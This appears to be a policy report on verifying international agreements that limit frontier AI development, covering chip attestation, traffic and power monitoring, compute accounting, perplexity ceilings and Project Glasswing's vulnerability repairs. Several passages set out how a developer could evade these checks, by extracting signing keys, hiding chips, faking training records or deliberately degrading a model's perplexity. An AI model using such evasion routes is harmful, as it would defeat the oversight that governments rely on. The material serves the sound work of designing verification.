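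In one layer, the chips would keep the records. A security feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could protect the developer's secrets. Both sides would read a test program in advance, the developer would feed in its encrypted model, and the program would output only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

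Someone trying to cheat would attack the chip, perhaps by extracting the secret key that signs the certificates, or would get the manufacturer to build in a weakness. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips would withstand a determined state, since a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security chips in 2020. Replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The US government would also have to trust certificates from Chinese chips, including Huawei's. A stricter version, in which chips refuse to run undeclared work, would come close to a foreclosure guarantee, but whoever held this control might be able to switch off a rival's data centres.

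Another layer would use separate devices to copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. A trusted computer would then check whether this traffic matched the declared job. To make sure the devices were not used for spying, both governments could agree on one simple design, take some of the devices apart, and keep them all off the internet. A cheater could encrypt the traffic or send it over connections that the devices did not cover. Capturing all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips, and nobody has finished the software to interpret the recorded data.

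Power meters and similar sensors could show how hard the chips were working without reading their data. Inspectors would compare the readings with the declared work, then re-run random pieces of it on other computers to check that the results matched. Because this would expose the developer's code and model, Baker and colleagues suggest doing it in a small computer centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and run the machines, and the developer's side would control everything that left the building, so that inspectors learned little more than whether the check had passed. A developer could still cheat by inventing records of a training run that never happened, or by declaring a needlessly slow job and using the spare time for something else. Researchers have only partial defences against these methods, and precise measurements might require millions of sensors.

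The other three layers rely on people, because it is hard to build a frontier model without many people knowing. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 85 core contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 712. In a whistleblower programme, employees would regularly visit an office that the inspectors controlled. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. An inspector could show each engineer the part of the declaration that covered their work and ask whether it was true. The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees could reveal, and nobody could hand over models or code.

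Inspectors could also interview staff who had not volunteered anything and look for inconsistencies, again keeping to agreed questions. National intelligence agencies could also watch for violations without the other side's cooperation, but their evidence is harder to show to others.

These layers need the least preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that gave the forbidden project to a few loyal people and watched them closely. They may also weaken as AI does more of the research.

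Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. If the layers were fully independent, two that each caught half of all cheats would together catch three quarters. But a hidden data centre would escape both the traffic recorders and the power meters, because inspectors can attach these devices only to chips they know about. To find hidden chips, inspectors would have to track every chip from the factory to the scrapheap or rely on someone telling them.

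### How soon inspectors could start

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long it would take to design and introduce many of these methods. "High" means that Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that someone would still have to invent something.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
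| Register of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors count the chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data passing between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Accounting for all the computing a data centre does | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Chips that report their own location | High | 2 to 4 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| A secure processor beside each chip, in a tamper-proof case | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

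Scher and Thiergart assume in their estimates that governments want an agreement about as much as the United States wanted action after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

The two papers differ most on what to do before the hardware is ready. Baker and colleagues put great weight on confidentiality, and expect that a cheater could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, governments would have to depend mainly on people. Scher and Thiergart would accept less confidentiality to move faster. Their inspectors could enter data centres, put up cameras, and read the code if necessary.

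They also like a cruder method, not among Baker and colleagues' six layers, which limits how much data groups of chips can exchange. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a small group of chips can answer a chatbot's customers and send out only text. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely in groups of, say, 128 and allow very little data between groups. They could check the cables with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. The limit would hinder some legitimate work, such as making videos, and better ways of training over slow connections might defeat it.

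The papers also differ on how large a cluster must be to need monitoring. Baker and colleagues think it may be practical to monitor only clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could split a forbidden job among many sites with 5,000 chips each, and that inspectors may eventually have to watch even smaller ones.

Neither view has been tested much. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side of AI verification, and that most of the promising methods had not become working prototypes. Scher and Thiergart's estimates count from when governments commit themselves, so the two years since they wrote do not show that the estimates were wrong.

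### A declared cluster in numbers

To see what inspectors would have to calculate, suppose an agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer declares a cluster of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and inspectors return every 90 days.

The example needs two assumptions about the chips. Baker and colleagues put an H100's top speed at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and note that training commonly achieves about half of a chip's top speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the largest run the cluster could finish between visits is:

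10,000 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 77 per cent of the limit. At the same speed, about 13,000 chips would reach the limit in 90 days, so 3,000 hidden chips working with the declared ones would be enough to break the agreement. This estimate is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Largest run by the declared chips | Hidden chips needed to reach the limit |
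|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 3,000 |
| The chips achieve 40 per cent of top speed | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 6,200 |
| The chips achieve 65 per cent of top speed | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | None |
| The developer uses more precise arithmetic, at half the speed | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 |
| The run lasts 120 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | None |

Two of the cases in the table require no hidden chips, so besides counting chips, inspectors have to know what the declared ones were doing.

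*Compute accounting* is a way to find out. The cluster has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the developer declares a permitted training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 8.4 million chip-hours at half speed, and inspectors confirm that another 11 million were used to serve customers. About 2.2 million chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for a run of roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 8 per cent of the limit. The inspectors could accept this gap without knowing how those hours were used.

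Some of the declared hours may be misleading, though. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations but its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who could measure only the total would not know whether a third of the operations were repeated calculations or were used for something else.

The same percentage error can be harmless in a small cluster and serious in a large one. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips do, and argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies had good reason to cheat. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, that is equivalent to about 600 chips. For a developer with 217,000 chips, it is about 13,000, which could complete the entire forbidden run in 90 days.

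Good accounting makes hidden chips less useful. If declared chips could not be used alongside them, 3,000 hidden chips would need about 390 days to reach the limit. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, so 3,000 would need about 3.6 megawatts. Around 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, and most data centres have nothing to do with AI, so it might be possible to hide the chips for 390 days.

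Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Tracking would work better for new chips than for the millions already in use, which no central register lists. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace, because smugglers avoid leaving records.

### Efficiency gains and limits on training

Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful as developers learned to do more with fewer of them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. In the example, the number of chips that could train an equally capable model in 90 days would fall like this:

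| Yearly gain in efficiency | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 13,000 | 4,300 | 1,400 |
| 60 times | 13,000 | 220 | 4 |

The last figure is hard to believe, and the fastest estimated rates may not last long. But even the slowest rate would bring the job within reach of a small data centre in two years.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore not have stopped most of them. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, may have used more than that.

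Governments could lower the limit to 10²⁵, but 1,300 H100s could then exceed it in 90 days, so inspectors would have to visit many more buildings. Governments could also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks some restriction of this kind would probably be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. Compliance would be much harder to check than the number of chips, because researchers can come up with more efficient methods anywhere.

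Limits on research as a whole may stay effective for longer than limits on each training run. Kaplan still thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and a developer may need it for many experiments before the final run. Dean and Larsen propose that companies disclose how much of their compute goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 66 per cent to 20 per cent and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. Auditors would have to decide which experiments counted as making models more capable, and a company under pressure might describe its most ambitious work as safety research.

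Inspectors could also measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A limit would apply even to a model that reached it with few chips by using a new method. But Kaplan warns that developers could game the measure. The measure also doesn't cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so developers might put more effort into that stage and stay under the limit. Inspectors would also need access to the model, and a government with a secret model could withhold it.

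*The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful about verification. It argues that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy, and that inspections have historically worked under those conditions. This may be true of one enormous government project, but it applies poorly to today's developers because, as Daley points out, the same cluster can serve customers, scientists and soldiers.

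### Rules about using a model

A limit on training does not affect models that already exist. Chinese officials who fear that Mythos could already be used against their power grid would gain little from a promise that Anthropic's next model will be smaller. They would want a rule against using Mythos to attack China, which would be much harder to verify than a limit on training.

According to Barnett, a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run a copy. Copies are also easy to hide, so a developer that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that it had deleted every copy, even if it had.

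Most of the six layers are also bad at detecting small jobs. If a few chips were used to plan a cyberattack, their power use could fall within the meters' margin of error, and a handful of people could run them. Baker and colleagues think only the chips' own records and the traffic recorders might detect such jobs. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a dangerous model in a few heavily guarded data centres and monitoring everything it does there. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so it can't be confined this way. Mythos conceivably could be, though protecting it from the most capable states could take years of work.

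Military sites would make even rules on training hard to verify. Barnett notes that governments may have many AI chips in secret facilities and refuse to let a rival count them. A Chinese inspector who could visit every commercial data centre in Virginia but no intelligence agency would learn little about military and intelligence use, which Beijing fears most.

Turning the chips off is a drastic measure that inspectors could verify quite easily. A data centre with no power cannot train or run anything. Barnett treats this as a last resort, as do Scher and Thiergart, because it would also stop all the useful work.

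### Who would sign and who would be inspected

Governments would sign the agreement, but private companies would have most of the chips, models and staff. Daley imagines an arrangement like the one for chemical plants. National law would require developers, cloud companies and other owners of large clusters to keep records they could not secretly alter. A technical body run by both countries would compare those records with the number of chips and ask for managed access if something looked wrong.

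American and Chinese law would have to establish several rights and duties that a treaty could not create by itself. The law would have to require companies to declare their chips and large training runs, including runs on rented machines. Inspectors would need a right to enter private buildings, and engineers would need protection if they reported a violation to a foreign inspector. The law would also have to specify whether a government could exempt its own contractors. If it could, a developer might move the forbidden work to a military customer without breaking domestic law.

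Even a proven violation might leave it unclear who was responsible. A company could cheat without telling its government, or a government could order the cheating and blame the company. Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud companies and host governments responsible for reporting violations, since they should notice before foreign inspectors do. A prompt report from Beijing, like an alert about an AI incident, would give Washington some reason to think Beijing had not been involved.

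That inference holds only if the government can see what its companies are doing. China already reviews AI services before launch and has more ways to make a developer cooperate, so it would have less excuse for missing a violation. The American government sees less, and a company might challenge an inspection in court. Chinese officials could mistake an ordinary lawsuit for deliberate obstruction unless the two governments had agreed beforehand on how long a company could delay.

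### Three inspections or seven

Even with better instruments, governments would have to decide how much checking is enough. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

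Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements, rather than seismologists' estimates, about how much doubt a government should accept and how much spying the inspectors might do. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, so the gap of four inspections was not the only obstacle. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that inspectors would have had to check.

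Daley also describes how people in the long argument over test bans used a real technical problem for political ends. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of a complete ban treated this as proof that nobody could enforce one. Supporters replied that muffling a test would be very difficult and that a country trying it would risk getting caught. Both sides had some scientific support, but governments could not determine from the science how much risk to take.

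The same argument could easily arise about the 3,000 hidden chips in the example. An American senator who wanted an agreement might say that 3,000 chips working alone would take more than a year to exceed the limit, and that someone would probably reveal them before then. A senator who opposed it might reply that next year's methods would need only a third as many operations. Both could be right, and whether they thought 3,000 chips was too many would depend mostly on how much they trusted China.

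Daley thinks AI could make this kind of disagreement worse. A developer that fears spying will reveal less, which leaves the other side less certain. Opponents of the agreement can then demand more intrusive inspections, which make the developer more afraid of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that can detect a forbidden training run from power readings might also reveal when a company's next model is due and which of its sites do military work. The developer also has to consider what a rival could learn from the same records with the software available five years later.

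Daley suggests that inspectors collect only what they need to answer the agreed question and let the inspected side check what they keep. Independent teams should also measure how often a method fails before politicians start arguing about it. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection each time an agreement was close, though it would not make suspicious governments trust each other.

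### What companies and governments could build first

Developers could start keeping the records that inspectors would need before any treaty is in place, including enough detail to re-run parts of a training job. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is a partial step towards this. The company released figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It also planned to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

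Foreign governments would still have to trust Anthropic's figures and its choice of evaluators. Meters that both sides had tested would give them better evidence. If OpenAI had had such meters in place when it stopped training its most capable models in September, officials in Beijing might have been able to confirm that it had moved the chips to other work.

Most of IFP's proposals concern how to develop that equipment. The think tank was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. IFP wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to lead a consortium with industry. Because a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, the consortium would lend researchers AI hardware that they could tamper with and even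 break. It would eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

IFP also proposes a contest in which people try to cheat. Each team would get a small cluster and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught and for proving that another team had broken one. The results would help answer the question that divided the negotiators in 1963, because governments would have evidence of how often a method failed against people trying hard to beat it. They would still have to decide what failure rate they could accept.

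The contest would be more useful if Chinese teams took part. An IFP report recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures together, but it also calls for tighter controls on chips and more spying on Chinese developers. An American official could see the controls and spying as sensible precautions in case there was no agreement, but a Chinese official might suspect that the inspections were also meant to collect intelligence, and might ask for fewer than the Americans wanted.

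Rivals have tested verification methods together before agreeing on a treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear tests, some of which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. The physics of an underground explosion didn't change in that time, but an AI inspector's methods might be out of date within a year or two.

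## Reducing the damage a rival's AI could do

A government's worry about a foreign developer depends on the *expected loss*, which is the chance of hostile use multiplied by the damage it would do. Reducing the possible damage can therefore reassure the government even if its view of the developer's intentions doesn't improve.

Suppose the Chinese government estimates a 30 per cent chance that somebody will use an American model to attack Chinese hospitals, and expects such an attack to do 200 units of damage. The expected loss is 60 units. Halving either the chance of an attack or the damage it would do reduces the expected loss to 30.

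The damage may be easier to reduce than Beijing's estimate of the chance that the developer is hostile. To halve that estimate by Bayes' rule, Beijing would have to see the developer do something that hostile developers do only about 41 per cent as often as benign ones, and most pledges are much weaker evidence than that. The hospitals might halve the damage by keeping spare copies of their records so that they could reopen in two days instead of four, and they could do this without learning anything about the developer.

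Better defences also give a frightened government less reason to attack first. In Patell and Guest's formula, a rival that would lose 20 by fighting now and 100 by being overpowered can tolerate a 20 per cent chance that the stronger side turns hostile. If its defences cut the loss from being overpowered to 50, it can tolerate a 40 per cent chance.

Repairing software may help little until nearly all the flaws are fixed, because an intruder needs only one. Suppose a hospital's network has 10 flaws and an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. If the hospital repairs five flaws, the chance is still 83 per cent, and it falls to 30 per cent only when a single flaw is left. Hospitals therefore also need defences that limit what an intruder can reach. Software repairs would not help with the danger Chen Yixin put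 first, that hostile groups would use AI to spread rumours and incite unrest.

### What Project Glasswing fixed

In April, Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access to Mythos for defensive work, besides the large American ones on the launch list, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, after consulting the US government. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new members include suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and estimates that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. In October the original members moved into a broader programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

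Some of the early repairs were to widely used software. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos also found a way for an ordinary user to take complete control of a computer running Linux. The maintainers of both systems fixed these flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

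Repairs went much more slowly in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures for flaws of high or critical severity:

| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos estimated that the flaw was serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed it was real | 1,587 |
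| They confirmed it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | About 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14 per cent of the reported flaws, including some whose severity only the model had judged. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and it had probably missed some patches in its count, but also that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

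In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched, that outsiders had to take Anthropic's data on trust, and that Mythos was not really better than other models at finding flaws. The complaint about patches was fair for open-source software in May, but not for Firefox. The claim about Mythos's ability is harder to defend, because Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

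Chinese organisations can install the repairs to Linux and Firefox like anyone else, but they gain little when an American bank repairs a program that only the bank uses. They may also hear about urgent flaws later than Glasswing's members do. According to Quartz (2026), Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued in May that no contract should stop an organisation from warning "relevant and trusted stakeholders" about urgent risks. Few people in Washington would consider a Chinese power company a trusted stakeholder.

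Anthropic provided a partial check on whether it was keeping flaws for later use. In April it published a cryptographic hash for many of the flaws it could not yet describe publicly. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that produces the same hash. When Anthropic later publishes a description, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash from April. If a hash still had no description years later, Chinese analysts could reasonably ask why. The check does not cover flaws for which Anthropic published no hash.

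### Who gets the model

At a private meeting in Singapore in the spring of 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic staff for access to Mythos, and the company refused. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, hosted the meeting as an unofficial dialogue, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and US officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

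Anthropic's existing policies suggest why it refused. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies, including their operations abroad, from using its services and warned that they could help put its technology to military use. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic also wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Under either policy, it would have refused even a Chinese hospital that only wanted to repair its own systems.

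Some invented numbers show how the same access could reassure Beijing and alarm Washington.

| | Beijing's expected loss from an American attack | Washington's expected loss from a Chinese attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares nothing | 20% × 100 = 20 | 10% × 100 = 10 |
| It gets flaws fixed in software both countries use | 20% × 75 = 15 | 10% × 75 = 7.5 |
| It gives China the model | 20% × 50 = 10 | 25% × 100 = 25 |

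With the model, Chinese defenders could search software that nobody abroad would check for them, so Beijing would gain more from it than from shared repairs. But Washington would expect Chinese hackers to use the model too, and its own expected loss would more than double. Shared repairs would make both governments safer in this example, though Beijing would still prefer the model.

An intermediary might narrow that gap. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body could eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. If China trusted such a body, its hospitals could submit their software and receive a list of repairs without getting access to the model. But they would have to show their code to outsiders, and the US government might object that a list of flaws in Chinese hospital software could also reveal flaws in American hospital software.

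Washington probably gained only a few months from the refusal. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and Chinese defenders could download GLM-5.3 by September.

Allies had trouble getting access as well. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later when the export directive took effect. On 26 June Washington let more than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American, use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to ‘trusted partners’* (2026). By early July Anthropic was working with the US government to include international partners.

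The Europeans may have lost their access because of suspicion of China. The White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, a person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. The evidence behind that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, European officials now know that Washington can cut off their use of an American model over fears about a third party, whereas a program that had already been repaired would have continued to protect them.

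### A ceiling on capability

A government may also fear what a developer will build next. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

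Altman and Brockman were mainly worried that people might lose control of AI. But the proposal might also reassure a rival, because no country could get very far ahead of another if everyone kept to the same limit.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed the text-prediction measure, called *perplexity*, eight days earlier. If a model has a perplexity of 2, its predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a guess at a coin toss. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2. Lower values mean better predictions. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

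Models could pass through that range quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take OpenAI almost 11 months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, which would give two governments very little time to agree on whether the safeguards are good enough.

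Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It misses what a model gains from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which the model practises tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well. On a scale of general capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

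In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how fast capability rises when perplexity stays the same. It rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best open models overall. A ceiling on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

If it does, the ceiling would shrink an American lead without ending it. Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months behind in both pretraining and reinforcement learning when the leader reaches the ceiling. Eight months later, the Chinese developer reaches the same perplexity, but it is still eight months behind in reinforcement learning. Its overall gap would then be about four months.

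Developers normally want their models to score well on tests, but to game this limit on pre-training perplexity they would want a worse score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and could stay within the limit. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do some good, especially alongside other measures.

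### Could a foreign government check it?

Beijing could not check such a limit from the figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own private code. Anthropic used different data and different units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work*).

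Log-perplexity depends partly on how a developer divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic divides each word into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 91. The model that divides the passage into 130 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.70, while the one that divides it into 180 has a log-perplexity of about 0.51 and seems to be far past the limit. Inspectors could fix this by dividing the total by the number of letters instead.

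Inspectors would also need a test text that no developer had seen and the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, which customers rarely get. With Confidential Computing, a chip feature that can keep a model encrypted during a test, they would see only the score, which reveals much less than most inspections do. American officials could run the same test themselves on any Chinese model whose developer had published that earlier version.

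A foreign government could eventually check the perplexity of a model it was shown, but it could not tell from the score whether the developer had deliberately spoiled the model's spelling or was running a better model elsewhere. Chinese officials could also learn very little from a good score about whether a model could break into their power grid. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development. That body would need to inspect chips and staff, as any other limit on training would require.

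### Why a government might refuse

Shared defences can make some systems less safe. Goldstein notes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security* that 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found were still undefended when Anthropic announced it. Many power stations and water systems run software that operators have not updated in years, because an update could break something else. Publishing a repair that they cannot install only helps attackers. Warning these operators privately first would help, as would Anthropic's more ordinary advice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, which teaches attackers nothing new.

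A smaller lead might also make a race more intense. If two developers are nearly level, one good month could put either in front, so neither wants to pause. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described that pressure in a blog post translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). He wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would develop anyway. But he also especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which is a reason to race against a developer that is far ahead. One post isn't enough to show which pressure is stronger, and Chinese developers probably feel both.

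Many American officials may simply prefer to lead. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the country leading in AI would shape the global order of this century (Chhabra, 2025). Someone who agrees could accept that an American lead frightens Beijing and still want it.

Whether it is wise for Washington to seek a lead in AI depends on what a frightened rival might do. Suppose the lead has a benefit of 10 but raises the chance of a serious conflict from 1 to 4 per cent. If the conflict would do harm of 200 on the same scale, the extra risk adds an expected harm of 6, and the lead is worth having. If it would do harm of 500, the extra risk adds 15, and Washington would be better off without the lead. Two officials who disagreed only about how much the lead raises the risk could reach opposite conclusions. Both could still support repairing software that both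 countries use and helping American hospitals recover faster from an attack, since neither measure requires giving up any of the lead.
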